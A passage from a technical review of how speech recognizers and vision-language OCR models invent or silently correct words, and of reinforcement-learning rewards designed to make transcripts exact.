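The mode-tag model had an F1 of 90.1% for fillers on what appear to be the same English clips, but the two studies used different recognizers and slightly different scoring. The choice between them depends more on the purpose than on these scores. Kim's method can't restore repetitions or false starts, so if the recognizer dropped the second "I" in "I uh I did not see him", it would still be missing. The method suits someone who already relies on Qwen3-ASR and only needs the fillers, but a linguist or a court would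 need the mode tags or something like them.

### Words that nobody said

Recognizers also write words that nobody said. This matters even more for a verbatim transcript, because readers will assume that each word in it was spoken.

The best-known evidence is *Careless Whisper* (2024), for which Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short interview clips through OpenAI's Whisper service in 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed every clip twice, days or weeks apart, and looked for extra text that differed between the two versions. In one clip, the speaker says "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added text about softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the second added text about sticks dipped in egg wash.

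This happened in 1.4% of the clips, and the true rate was probably higher, since the method missed any text that Whisper invented the same way twice. The measured rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Long pauses may explain part of the difference, because clips with more silence were more likely to have invented text. About 38% of the faulty transcripts contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, made-up names or false health information.

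Whisper improved quickly, and by December 2023 its transcripts of only 12 of the 187 affected clips still contained invented text. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others. They found no similar cases and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. However, they had selected the clips because Whisper failed on them, which favored the other services.

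*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, June 2026) presents 3,611 clips from company earnings calls, each transcribed by seven recognizers, including three from Nvidia. Annotators listened to every clip and marked transcribed words that matched nothing in the audio. All seven recognizers had invented words. The rates ranged from 21.4% of clips for CrisperWhisper to 43.8% for Whisper large-v2, the model it came from. These rates are far higher than in normal use because the researchers chose clips on which the recognizers disagreed. CrisperWhisper's result shows that training on verbatim transcripts doesn't have to make a recognizer invent more words.

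Most of the invented words were ordinary ones, such as "you", "okay" and "thank you", which makes them hard to notice. For the average recognizer, ten phrases accounted for 55% of them. Some appeared in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%, and the best automatic detector that Barański and colleagues tested on Whisper large-v3 reached an F1 score of only 56.1%.

The correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of such files, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. The study's own model, which learns to estimate how uncertain the audio is, did so for 4.5%. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% for Whisper large-v3 from earlier research. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) found that the same model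 wrote words for 61.9% of silent clips, 97.0% of music clips and 89.9% of clips with other sounds. The rate depends heavily on the type of audio and on what counts as text. If a lone full stop counts, Zolkepli's three rates all become 100%.

The language prior is a likely cause, since a recognizer has little other information when there is no speech. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports direct signs of this in a recognizer built on a small language model. Its deeper layers attended considerably to the audio when it wrote a word that was spoken, but almost entirely to text when it invented one.

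Yan and colleagues then added layers that attend only to the audio, and also a component that estimates which sounds occur when. Inserted words fell from 3.69% to 0.74% of reference words. They also report that the "hallucination error rate", which they define as invented words divided by reference words, fell from 52.0% to 8.7%. These figures can't fit that definition, because invented words are one type of inserted word, so the hallucination rate can't exceed the insertion rate. The figures may be shares of something else, so the drop in insertions is safer evidence. With larger language models, overall accuracy improved but the hallucination rate rose from 8.7% to 12.8%, as one would expect if a larger model has a stronger prior.

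Training on recordings without speech, paired with empty transcripts, can reduce the text that a recognizer invents. Such examples made up 1% of CrisperWhisper's training data. The model invented no harmful text on the clips that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, but it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports cutting invented text on non-speech audio by more than 80% without losing accuracy on speech.

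Zolkepli shows that training a model to write nothing when no one is speaking can also make it leave out real speech. A Malay version of Whisper, whose developers had added a lot of non-speech audio to its training, produced the least text of five models on silence, music and noise. But when a speaker really said a phrase that Whisper often invents, such as "thank you for watching", it transcribed the phrase only 41.1% of the time. It also returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a speaker repeated a word or phrase, though a verbatim transcript has to preserve such repetitions.

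Zolkepli's solution is to train on silence and noise with empty transcripts, as well as on recordings in which the phrases Whisper tends to invent are really spoken. To make these recordings, Zolkepli took public lists of 40,891 such phrases, selected those seen at least twice, and had speech synthesizers say them in 83 languages. The table compares the best resulting model with the original and with the Malay version. Lower numbers are better in every row except the third.

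| Test | Whisper large-v3 | Malay version | Trained on both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words written on silent clips | 61.9% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| Words written on real recordings without speech | 99.9% | 8.5% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases transcribed | 69.8% | 41.1% | 82.7% |
| WER on English audiobooks | 3.5% | 10.6% | 4.1% |
| Average CER over 58 languages | 30.5% | 168.1% | 39.8% |

The 99.9% in the second row is inflated because Zolkepli collected most of those recordings by searching for ones on which large-v3 wrote words. The new model still wrote words on almost half of them. It also got worse in other languages, and testing only in English would have missed most of that damage.

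Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether the training data included the spoken phrases. Including them reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved the transcription of real phrases in 32. This is strong evidence that the extra speech helped, but those particular phrases may not have been necessary. Including them also lowered the share of training clips with an empty transcript from 77% to 47%, so adding the same amount of ordinary speech might have helped too. Training a third set of models with ordinary speech instead would show whether the specific phrases matter.

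It also isn't clear which parts of a model to retrain. Calm-Whisper's developers adjusted only some of its attention heads. In Zolkepli's experiments, models with only their attention layers trained still wrote words for at least 76% of the recordings without speech. Training the feed-forward layers as well lowered that percentage in all 15 comparisons when the data included the spoken phrases, but in only 7 of 15 when it didn't.

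Recognizers trained on Whisper's output can inherit the problem. Developers usually delete clips with invented transcripts before they train a new model, which cleans the data but also removes examples that could teach the model to write nothing when there is no speech. Such examples are already rare in speech collections because people usually cut out the parts without speech. Zolkepli's search for invented text and endless repetition flagged 54.7% of clips from an uncut YouTube collection, but only 0.41% of clips from a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos cut to speech.

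Without retraining the recognizer, a user can run a separate speech detector and discard any text from stretches where it finds no speech. A list of phrases that recognizers often invent also helps, but only for those stretches. Applying the list to the whole transcript would also delete a "thank you" that a witness really said.

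## How often models rewrite the text on a page

How often a vision-language model rewrites a page depends on the model and on how unusual the text is. In a test with clean page images, models restored between 0% and about 5% of scrambled words to their original form. In another test, on eighteenth-century Russian books, every model replaced one obsolete letter at least 60% of the time.

### Clean pages with altered words

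Lee and colleagues, who work at Amazon, published the broadest test in July 2026. Their benchmark, FaithC4, contains 1,455 single-page documents made from web text: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. The researchers rendered an unaltered version of each page and up to three altered ones:

- **Scrambled:** the inner letters of a word change places, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Chinese has no such version because it doesn't put spaces between words.
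- **Random:** random letters replace the whole word, as in "xkpmewqi".
- **Lookalike:** similar-looking letters replace the real ones, as in "stsndord".

Each kind of alteration changed about 5% of the characters, which in English meant 4% to 8% of the words. The general-purpose models were told to output all the text on the page, with no mention of errors.

The 15 systems were two traditional OCR programs (Tesseract and docTR), five vision-language models built for reading documents, and eight general-purpose ones. The table shows how much the alterations raised WER in English, with ranges covering all three kinds.

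| Systems | Increase in WER (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Traditional OCR | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Document models | 0.1 to 3.4 |
| Six general-purpose models | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| InternVL3.5-4B (general-purpose) | 3.2 to 6.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash (general-purpose) | 0 to 0.2 |

Gemini-3-Flash did as well as the traditional programs, so general-purpose models aren't necessarily bad at copying text exactly. Lee and colleagues say that traditional OCR was the most robust type in all three languages, but their results outside English support this less clearly. In Korean, random syllables raised Tesseract's WER by 3.6 points, the largest increase for any system, and its WER was already 40% on unaltered text. In Chinese, the alterations didn't make Qwen3-VL-4B any worse.

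The study also sorted the errors on scrambled words by type. Its figures are shares of errors, so multiplying each one by the model's error rate gives a rough estimate of how often the model rewrote a scrambled word.

| Model | Scrambled words with an error | Share of those errors that restored the original | Scrambled words rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
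| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.0% | 31% | 1.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 2.0% | 54% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Tesseract | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |

The alterations also caused errors in unaltered words. On scrambled pages, Qwen3-VL-4B got 2.9% of the unaltered words wrong, 7.3 times its error rate on clean pages. This was the largest increase among the general-purpose models. The error rate of olmOCR-2, a document model, rose about ninefold, from 0.42% to 3.76%. The traditional programs' error rates rose by a factor of 2.7 at most.

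Most of the increase in WER comes from extra errors in words that were not scrambled. A typical English page has 600 words, of which about 44 are scrambled. olmOCR-2 would get about two of the 44 wrong, one of them by restoring the original word. It would also get about 21 of the other 556 words wrong, compared with two or three on a clean page. Lee and colleagues suggest that rewriting and these extra errors have a common cause. But they count changed and missing words together, so the model may have skipped some text rather than rewritten it.

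Accuracy on clean pages doesn't predict these extra errors. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both got 0.35% of words wrong on clean English pages. On scrambled pages, Gemini-3-Flash got 0.41% of the unaltered words wrong, while Qwen3.5-4B got 2.18% wrong.

### What happens inside the model

To find out why a model rewrites some words and not others, Lee and colleagues examined the 36-layer model Qwen3-VL-4B. They highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked the model to reply with only that word. They then took the model's internal values from just before it answered and compared them with its values for the unaltered page. A similarity of 1 would mean the two sets of values followed the same pattern.

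The model paid more attention to a scrambled word than to the same word unaltered, about twice as much in one early layer and again near the end, so a lack of attention doesn't seem to explain why it rewrites words. Its internal values for altered and unaltered words were almost the same through layer 12 and diverged from about layer 16. By the last layer, their average similarity was 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for lookalikes and 0.32 for random letters.

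The model rewrote 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of the lookalikes, but none of the random ones. This supports the earlier suggestion that the language prior changes a word only when a specific, likelier word can replace it. The rate for scrambled words is about four times the estimate for full pages, so asking about a single word may encourage rewriting.

Of the 20 scrambled words that the model rewrote, 19 were in the quarter with the highest similarity in the last layer, or about 19% of the words in that quarter. Lee and colleagues report 4.66%, which is 19 divided by all 409 scrambled words. They conclude that the model rewrites a word when its internal representation stays close to the original.

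This may be partly circular, though, because the last layer largely determines what the model writes next. If the model is about to write "problem" for both versions of a page, its last-layer values should be similar whatever the cause. A difference in an earlier layer would be more convincing if it predicted which words the model would rewrite.

The model rewrote short scrambled words most often. It changed 8% to 10% of those with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none of the 138 longer ones. With a sample of that size, the true rate for longer words could still be about 2%. A long word is also much harder to recognize when scrambled than when it has an ordinary typo, so the model may still rewrite long words with one wrong letter.

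### Prompts, model size and product codes

Lee and colleagues also warned two models that the page might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters, and told them to copy everything without correcting it. This reduced the increase in word error rate (WER) from clean to scrambled pages by 30% to 48%, but made the models slightly worse on clean pages. Qwen3-VL-4B's WER on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%, so its total WER on scrambled pages fell by only about a quarter, from 2.33% to 1.73%. Qwen3.5-4B's fell by about a fifth. Switching on step-by-step reasoning added little, because neither model wrote any real reasoning for this task.

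Larger models read clean pages better but didn't consistently reproduce altered ones more faithfully. In the Qwen3.5 family, the average increase in WER was 1.6 points for the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters), 0.8 for the 2-billion model and between 1.2 and 1.3 for the three larger ones. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 2-billion model again had the smallest increase.

A further test used 150 real documents containing Amazon product codes, which are strings of ten letters and digits such as "B0CNSR37BD". Five vision-language models searched for the codes directly in the page images. In a second setup, an OCR system transcribed the pages and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the codes. The median F1 score was 69% for the direct method and 93% with separate transcription. With docTR as the transcriber, it was 96%.

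This comparison is biased toward separate transcription, because the direct models were small and had to both find and read the codes, while in the other setup a much stronger model found them. The errors are probably misreadings rather than rewriting, since a product code has no more likely version for a model to substitute.

Pages made entirely of random letters are much harder. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, the traditional program PaddleOCR-v5 read such pages with 90% precision, about five points less than on normal text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 51 points. DeepSeek-OCR lost 68 points in the mode that compresses the image most, where it turned "EYuoV qUtjpy" into "E'vuol u'qtippy". Its precision rose from 20% in that mode to 62% in the least compressed mode tested, so a model probably guesses more when it gets too little detail from the image.

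### Old books

Historical documents contain many spellings that are unusual today but were correct for their time. *Reading or Guessing?* tested five vision-language models on 90 pages from printed editions of Ancient Greek texts and compared them with Tesseract and with Kraken, a traditional recognizer trained on similar editions.

The best vision-language model, LightOnOCR-1B, had the same median character error rate as Kraken, 4.1%. But Kraken copied 53% of the lines perfectly and LightOnOCR-1B 27%, because Kraken's errors were concentrated in fewer lines. The vision-language models' errors were also harder to notice. When these models got the letters of a word wrong, they produced another real Greek word 27% of the time, compared with 17% for Kraken and 21% for Tesseract.

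In the study, thoroughly scrambling the letters on a page raised the vision-language models' median character error rate by 13 to 42 points in Greek and 11 to 26 in Arabic, compared with 3 to 6 points for the traditional programs. Moving whole words around raised the vision-language models' rate by at most 0.6 points in Greek and 1.7 in Arabic. These models seem to rely much more on ordinary spelling than on ordinary word order.

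However, a fluent error doesn't prove that the model ignored the page. The researchers measured how much the image raised the probability of each token a model wrote. For olmOCR-2 on Greek, the image contributed less to whole-word substitutions than to small misreadings such as a wrong accent, as expected if the language prior caused the substitutions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image contributed more to whole-word substitutions than to small misreadings.

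The clearest evidence that models modernize spelling comes from Russian. *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs* (Levchenko, 2025) tested 11 models on 1,030 pages from books printed between 1750 and 1800. A 1918 reform abolished several of the letters in these books, and modern editions of older works nearly always use the new spelling, so models have been trained on far more modernized text than original text.

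The models often replaced the old letter ѣ with the modern е, or dropped the silent ъ at the end of a word. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 92% of the ѣ's and 93% of the ъ's, but no model kept more than 30% of the ї's, and the worst kept 2%. The models usually wrote і instead, which differs only by a dot. Levchenko argues that the models recognize ї and correct it, though some of these cases could be misreadings.

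Some models also made the text look older than it was by inserting medieval letters that Peter the Great's reform had removed from ordinary printing by 1710, often where a medieval scribe would have used them. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this about once per document, and Claude 3.7 never did. The models may have learned what "old Russian" looks like in general without distinguishing the twelfth century from the eighteenth. In the Bayesian account, this would mean that their prior favors the wrong period.

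Levchenko seems to go too far in concluding that models can't learn to separate the periods unless their training text comes with dates. A Russian prompt describing the typeface and period significantly improved how well the models preserved the old letters. Medieval insertions also fell, from 0.23 to 0.13 per document, but that could be chance. A small recognizer that Levchenko trained, without any dates, on 575 corrected pages had a CER of 1.83%, compared with 3.36% for the best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

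Even training on exact transcripts doesn't always stop models from modernizing spelling. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) trained two systems on about 195,000 lines of eighteenth-century print, with transcripts that kept the old spelling. The systems were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, and TrOCR, a smaller model designed only for reading text. On about 10,000 new lines of English, Qwen had a character error rate (CER) of 0.60% and TrOCR had one of 1.05%.

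Qwen was more accurate overall, but it sometimes changed "Antient" to "Ancient" and "imploy" to "employ". It also turned "rigorously enforced" into "merely enforced". TrOCR mostly normalized only joined letters such as "æ", but its misreadings were more likely to spread along the line. Vesalainen and colleagues don't count the modernized spellings separately, so it isn't clear how common they were, but they can't have been very frequent at a character error rate of 0.60%.

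### Archives and student work

Gardella and colleagues tested 17 models on 175 pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship, most of them typewritten and all scanned from poor microfilm. The best, Qwen 3.6 with reasoning, had a median character error rate of 1.7% and a median word error rate of 5%, against 5.7% and 25% for docTR, the best traditional program. But Qwen's mean character error rate was 11%, because it failed badly on a few pages. Models sometimes skipped large parts of a page or repeated themselves endlessly, often after a long row of dots.

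Models that accepted a prompt were told to preserve spelling and not to invent missing text. They still corrected some misspellings, and did so inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" (bees, properly "abejas") but left "permamentes" (permanent, properly "permanentes"). A reader who finds one preserved typo therefore can't assume that the model kept the others.

In the more serious errors, models added names to lists and replaced some people and countries with others, usually where the page was clearly legible. In one example where nothing was legible, most of the models wrote plausible words, although the prompt had told them to mark unreadable text. In archives that people use to investigate human rights abuses, an extra name in a list could do real harm. The study describes these errors but doesn't count them, so it doesn't show how common they are.

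Homework is a different problem because a teacher needs to see the student's mistakes. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,334 handwritten solutions from a university course on electrical circuits, and about 28% of the solutions were wrong. Experts checked nearly verbatim transcripts of 513 solutions, with diagrams described in words.

The share of transcripts with at least one error ranged from 38% for Gemini 3 Pro to 85% for Qwen3-VL-8B, with GPT-5.1 at 72%. The Gemini models may have had a small advantage, because the experts started from a transcript by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also judged the other models' errors. The study counts every misread symbol and diagram as an error, so these figures are a poor measure of how often a model corrected a student.

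When GPT-5.1 graded the transcripts, only 8% to 20% of the transcription errors led to a grading error. Its deductions exactly matched the expert's for 74% of solutions when it used Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts, about the same as with the experts' own transcripts, and for 57% when it used Qwen3-VL-8B's.

Sun and colleagues then had GPT-5.1 look for likely transcription errors and send uncertain cases to a teaching assistant. On 821 other solutions, this raised exact agreement from 70% to 74% with Gemini 2.5 Pro's transcripts, and only 3.3% of solutions needed human review. The system rechecked only solutions that had lost points, which is a sensible way to prevent unfair deductions. But if a model had silently corrected a student's mistake, the student would probably have received full marks and the system wouldn't have rechecked the solution.

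### A long modern report

A test on modern print produced much better results. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* compared nine tools on a 317-page Canadian report about a mass shooting. The consortium, which promotes accessible publishing, wanted to know whether such tools can convert PDFs for people who use braille or screen readers. Each conversion had about 70,000 words of comparable text, so the two million in the title is presumably the total for all conversions.

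When testers checked Gemini Flash 3.5's output against the printed page, they found only four changes. Gemini had corrected "theme" to "them" and "came" to "come", changed the spelling of an Indigenous place name, and misread the surname "Mae" as "Mac". The testers had first compared the output with the text stored in the PDF and found that 3.3% of words differed, but most of those differences were errors in the stored text, such as "COvID-19" and missing spaces.

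The testers then told Gemini to copy character for character and not to correct anything, even if it was clearly wrong. In five runs with this prompt, it made zero to two changes per run, none of which affected the meaning. Other tools that use language models did worse:

- **Marker** made the same seven changes in all seven runs, including "denturist" (someone who makes dentures) to "dentist".
- **Mistral OCR** changed "Portapique", the community where the shootings began, to "Portuguese" at least three times in every run.
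- **Equalify Reflow**, which has Claude edit each page, replaced about 260 double quotation marks with single ones. It also paraphrased, for example changing "reading about the shootings" to "hearing about the shootings", and in one run it changed Highway 4 to Highway 2.
- **PaddleOCR-VL** made 8 to 12 errors per run, such as "disserved" to "dissolved" and "11:30" to ":30".

Four changes in 70,000 words is very few, but a professionally edited report has little to correct. The tools' changes suggest that the source had at least four grammar or spelling errors: "theme", "came", "that" for "than" and "provided" for "provide". With the original prompt, Gemini corrected two of the four, though that is a tiny sample. Such corrections are mostly acceptable when converting a published report, but not when transcribing a suspect's handwritten statement.

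### When a traditional recognizer is the better choice

The table compares these studies' best results on unaltered pages. The first two rows show WER and the others CER. For the Greek, Arabic and Uruguayan pages, the figures are medians.

| Pages | Ready-made traditional program | Best vision-language model | Recognizer trained on similar pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean English | 0.3% | 0.1% | Not tested |
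| Clean Korean | 40.1% | 4.0% | Not tested |
| Ancient Greek editions | 7.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Arabic books | 24.6% | 10.5% | 3.1% |
| Russian, 1750–1800 | 21.6% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Uruguayan microfilm | 5.7% | 1.7% | Not tested |

A ready-made traditional program is a good choice when odd spellings, names or codes matter, if the print is clean and the program supports the language well. On clean English pages, Tesseract made about one more error per page than the best vision-language model. In the DAISY test, the traditional program ABBYY FineReader 14 preserved all the typos in the report. Its only errors were seven accented or foreign letters, and adding French to its language settings fixed six of them.

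A misread letter, such as "franpais" for "français", is also easier to find than a fluent substitution, because a spelling checker will flag it. A spelling checker won't catch every error, though, since Vesalainen and colleagues found that many of TrOCR's errors were real words.

The output of traditional programs needs much more correction on difficult pages. docTR got a quarter of the words in the Uruguayan archive wrong, so many that its ability to preserve misspellings hardly matters. For such pages, a vision-language model explicitly told not to correct the text is the better starting point, provided someone checks the names, dates and numbers against the image. Vision-language tools can also restore headings, lists and reading order, which a person might otherwise have to add to a traditional program's output.

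For a large collection of similar pages, training a recognizer is often the best option, but someone has to correct the training pages by hand. Levchenko needed 575 pages, or about 16,000 lines. Vesalainen and colleagues used 62,000 hand-corrected lines, plus a larger number that they generated or matched to existing transcripts. That work could be worthwhile for a library with thousands of books from the same period, but probably not for a historian with one box of letters.

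## Reinforcement learning with rewards for exact transcription

Several developers now train document-reading models with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's transcripts. Most of their rewards do little to discourage rewriting. A study from September 2026 used a reward designed for exact copying. On a hard test, its small model preserved 4% of the misspelled words before training and 60% afterwards.

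### How GRPO works

Most of these developers use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models to solve math problems. For a page image, it works like this:

1. **Sample a group.** The model transcribes the page several times. Sampling is random, so the outputs differ.
2. **Score each output.** A program compares the output with the correct text and gives it a reward, usually between 0 and 1.
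3. **Compare the scores.** The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's *advantage*.
4. **Update the model.** Training raises the probability of every token in the outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. A cap keeps each update small, and many versions also penalize the model for moving too far from where it started.

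As a formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

An older method called PPO needs a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how well an output should score. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves a lot of memory. But the advantage then depends entirely on the other outputs in the group, so developers often sample more outputs per prompt than they would with PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 per question, and the document readers described below sampled 8 to 28 per page.

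Every token in an output gets the same advantage. If a transcript of 1,000 tokens scores below the mean because of one silent correction, training also makes the 999 correct tokens slightly less likely. Over many outputs this effect mostly cancels out, because the correct tokens appear in good and bad transcripts alike, but the model still learns slowly from single-letter errors.

### Why edit similarity alone is a weak reward

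In the earlier example, the page has 3,500 characters and 40 misspelled words. A faithful output with a few misread characters scores 0.999 on edit similarity and 1.0 on perturbed-word recall. An output that silently corrects 12 of the misspellings scores 0.993 on edit similarity and 0.70 on perturbed-word recall.

The gap in edit similarity is only 0.006. If the group contained just these two outputs, the size of the gap wouldn't matter, because dividing by the standard deviation would give them advantages of +1 and −1. But real outputs also differ in formatting. Suppose the group has two more outputs with the same words and about 35 extra formatting marks, such as asterisks around bold text. The marks lower edit similarity by 0.010, more than the 12 corrections do.

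| Output | Edit similarity | Advantage | Equal blend with recall | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.999 | +1.4 | 0.9995 | +1.0 |
| Faithful, extra marks | 0.989 | −0.3 | 0.9945 | +1.0 |
| Corrected | 0.993 | +0.3 | 0.8465 | −1.0 |
| Corrected, extra marks | 0.983 | −1.4 | 0.8415 | −1.0 |

If edit similarity were the only reward, training would discourage one of the faithful outputs and encourage one of the corrected ones. Weighting edit similarity and recall equally widens the gap between the faithful and corrected outputs to 0.153, about 30 times the effect of the formatting marks. Both faithful outputs then have a positive advantage.

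The difference is even larger when a page has few misspellings. In the September study, Wang and colleagues trained on pages in which three or four words each had one letter changed. If a model corrected three such words on a page of 3,500 characters, edit similarity would fall by less than 0.001, but the blended reward would fall by about 0.5.

Recall alone would be a poor reward because it ignores the rest of the page, and because a model could write several spellings of a doubtful word and get credit for one of them. Edit similarity corrects both weaknesses.

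### Groups that teach the model nothing

If every output in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that page. This happens when the model always succeeds or always fails in the same way. To remove tasks that are too easy, *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has the model attempt each task 16 times before training and discards those it already solves consistently.

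Nearly identical rewards may be worse than identical ones. Suppose all the outputs correct the same misspellings and differ only in a few line breaks. The standard deviation of the rewards is then tiny, and dividing by it turns this trivial difference into advantages of normal size. The model would learn about line breaks but not about preserving the original spelling.

GRPO also can only reinforce outputs the model already produces. Before training, the small open model Qwen3.5-2B preserved just 7% of the altered words on Wang and colleagues' test pages. If it preserved each word independently at that rate, eight transcripts of a page with three altered words would include one that preserved all three only 0.3% of the time, so a reward that required a perfect transcript would almost always be zero.

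Recall helps here because it gives partial credit. On the same assumption, at least one of the eight transcripts would preserve an altered word about 83% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since a model that corrects a word once is likely to correct it again.

### Rewards in current document readers

*olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) scores transcripts with unit tests, which are pass-or-fail checks. A test might check that a phrase appears exactly, that one passage comes before another, that a table cell has the right neighbor, or that a formula looks right when displayed. The reward is the fraction of tests that the transcript passes.

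Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI argue that edit distance often penalizes harmless differences. A caption beside the main text could reasonably come before or after it, but only one order matches the reference. Different code can also represent the same formula. Yet edit distance can give partial credit to a transcript that puts the caption in the middle of the main text.

To produce enough tests, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 imitate real document pages as web pages, at about 12 cents per page. A program turned these into images and derived the tests from the web pages' code, producing 2,186 pages and 30,381 tests. If Claude misread the original document, the training data were still correct, because the image and the tests both came from Claude's version. But any typo Claude corrected was also missing from the training page, so these pages probably gave the model few errors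 to practice preserving.

The model produced 28 transcripts of each page. The researchers trained six versions with different random seeds and averaged their weights. Together, the new pages, the reinforcement learning and the averaging raised the score on olmOCR-Bench, the group's own benchmark, from 78.5 to 82.4. Most of the improvement was in structure. The score for tables rose by 12 points, while the score for long passages of tiny text rose by only 0.7. Pages had an average of 14 tests each, so most words had no test of their own. This may help explain why olmOCR 2 still rewrote some scrambled words on FaithC4.

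Some of these tests reward leaving out headers, footers and page numbers, which suits someone who wants clean running text but conflicts with exact transcription. Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin (2026), in *LightOnOCR*, reversed these tests to reward their model, LightOnOCR-2-1B, for including this text. They point out that an empty page would get a perfect score on the original tests. They also penalized endless repetition, which fell from 1.14% of outputs to 0.50%, and rewarded formulas that display without errors.

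Reinforcement learning raised LightOnOCR-2's score on olmOCR-Bench, excluding the header and footer tests, from 81.8 to 83.2. But its edit distance for English text on OmniDocBench, a general test of document reading, worsened from 0.059 to 0.082. When Taghadouini and colleagues applied the same training to their previous model, its edit distance rose from 0.090 to 0.267. They give this measure less weight because it is sensitive to formatting. Formatting may well explain most of the change, but the models might also have copied words less exactly. Counting changed words separately would show whether they did.

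The Chinese company Tencent trained HunyuanOCR-1.5, a model with 1 billion parameters, using rewards based on edit distance for plain text and separate scores for tables and charts. Half of a table's score depends on its content and half on its structure. The order of rows and columns doesn't affect a chart's score. A transcript gets a reward of zero if it is too long or ends by repeating the same short piece of text over and over.

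Li and colleagues designed the text reward to stop the model from producing plausible text that isn't on the page. They also created CHAOS-Bench to test for this. On each page of an academic paper, they changed one letter in two or three words so that the result wasn't a real word. A model's score is the share of these altered words that it preserves.

HunyuanOCR-1.5 did best of the six document models compared, but it preserved only 14% of the altered words. The others preserved 3% to 6%. On OmniDocBench, HunyuanOCR-1.5 scored 94.7 out of 100, the highest of the document models that read a whole page in one pass.

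The two results are compatible because a model earns the same reward on ordinary pages whether it reads the text or guesses it. Reinforcement learning can favor reading only if some training pages contain text the model wouldn't expect, such as odd spellings, and the correct answers preserve that text.

Using another model's transcripts as references is also risky, because that model may have silently corrected typos. The supervised training data for olmOCR 2 came from GPT-4.1, and much of the data for LightOnOCR-2 came from a larger Qwen model. If a developer calculates edit similarity against a transcript with a corrected typo, the model being trained earns a higher reward for reproducing the correction than for copying the original text exactly.

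### GAD-RL: adding a teacher that has the answer

Wang and colleagues included altered words in the training pages and the reward. Their mix has 14,400 pages, three ordinary pages for every two altered ones. The reward is edit similarity for ordinary pages and the equal blend for altered ones. Each training step uses 48 pages with eight transcripts per page, so the 300 steps cover the mix once and produce about 115,000 transcripts.

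Their method, GAD-RL, combines GRPO with guidance from another model, called the teacher. The model in training is the student.

1. **Train the teacher.** The teacher starts as a copy of the student and practices on 200,000 text-only examples. It has to copy each text exactly, changing at most the marks around headings and the whole document. About 10% of the eligible words are misspelled. After this practice, the teacher's weights stay fixed.
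2. **Give it the correct text.** When the student transcribes a page, the teacher receives the reference text but not the image. It therefore doesn't have to read anything.
3. **Compare every token.** At each point in the student's transcript, the teacher calculates its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward them. If all eight transcripts say "problem" where the page has "prbolem", the teacher can still make the printed spelling more likely.
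4. **Apply the gate.** If any of the eight transcripts has a reward of at least 0.95, the program switches off the teacher for that page. The researchers chose a threshold below 1 to allow for small formatting differences.
5. **Reduce its influence.** On other pages, the teacher's influence shrinks as the group's mean reward rises. The researchers call this attenuation.

If R is the mean reward, the attenuation factor is:

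f(R) = (e^(−3R) − e^(−3)) / (1 − e^(−3))

The teacher's weight is 1 when the mean reward is 0, about 0.18 at 0.5 and about 0.02 at 0.9. The teacher also has less influence on any token where the student gives a very low probability to the teacher's first choice. This avoids abrupt changes but slows some useful corrections.

The gate works well with the blended reward. A transcript that preserves three of four altered words and is otherwise perfect gets a reward of about 0.875, so the teacher continues to help. If a transcript preserves all four and has an edit similarity of at least 0.90, its reward is at least 0.95 and the teacher stops.

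Wang and colleagues weakened the teacher's influence over time because its guidance got worse as the student improved. They measured this by training a student with GRPO alone and having the teacher score the student's transcripts of 1,000 other pages. They counted guidance as helpful if the teacher gave a correct token a clearly higher probability than the student did, or a wrong token a clearly lower one. Before training, guidance on the altered words was helpful about 13 times as often as it was harmful. After 300 steps, it was harmful about nine times as often as it was helpful. By then the student was getting nearly all the altered words right, so there was little left to correct.

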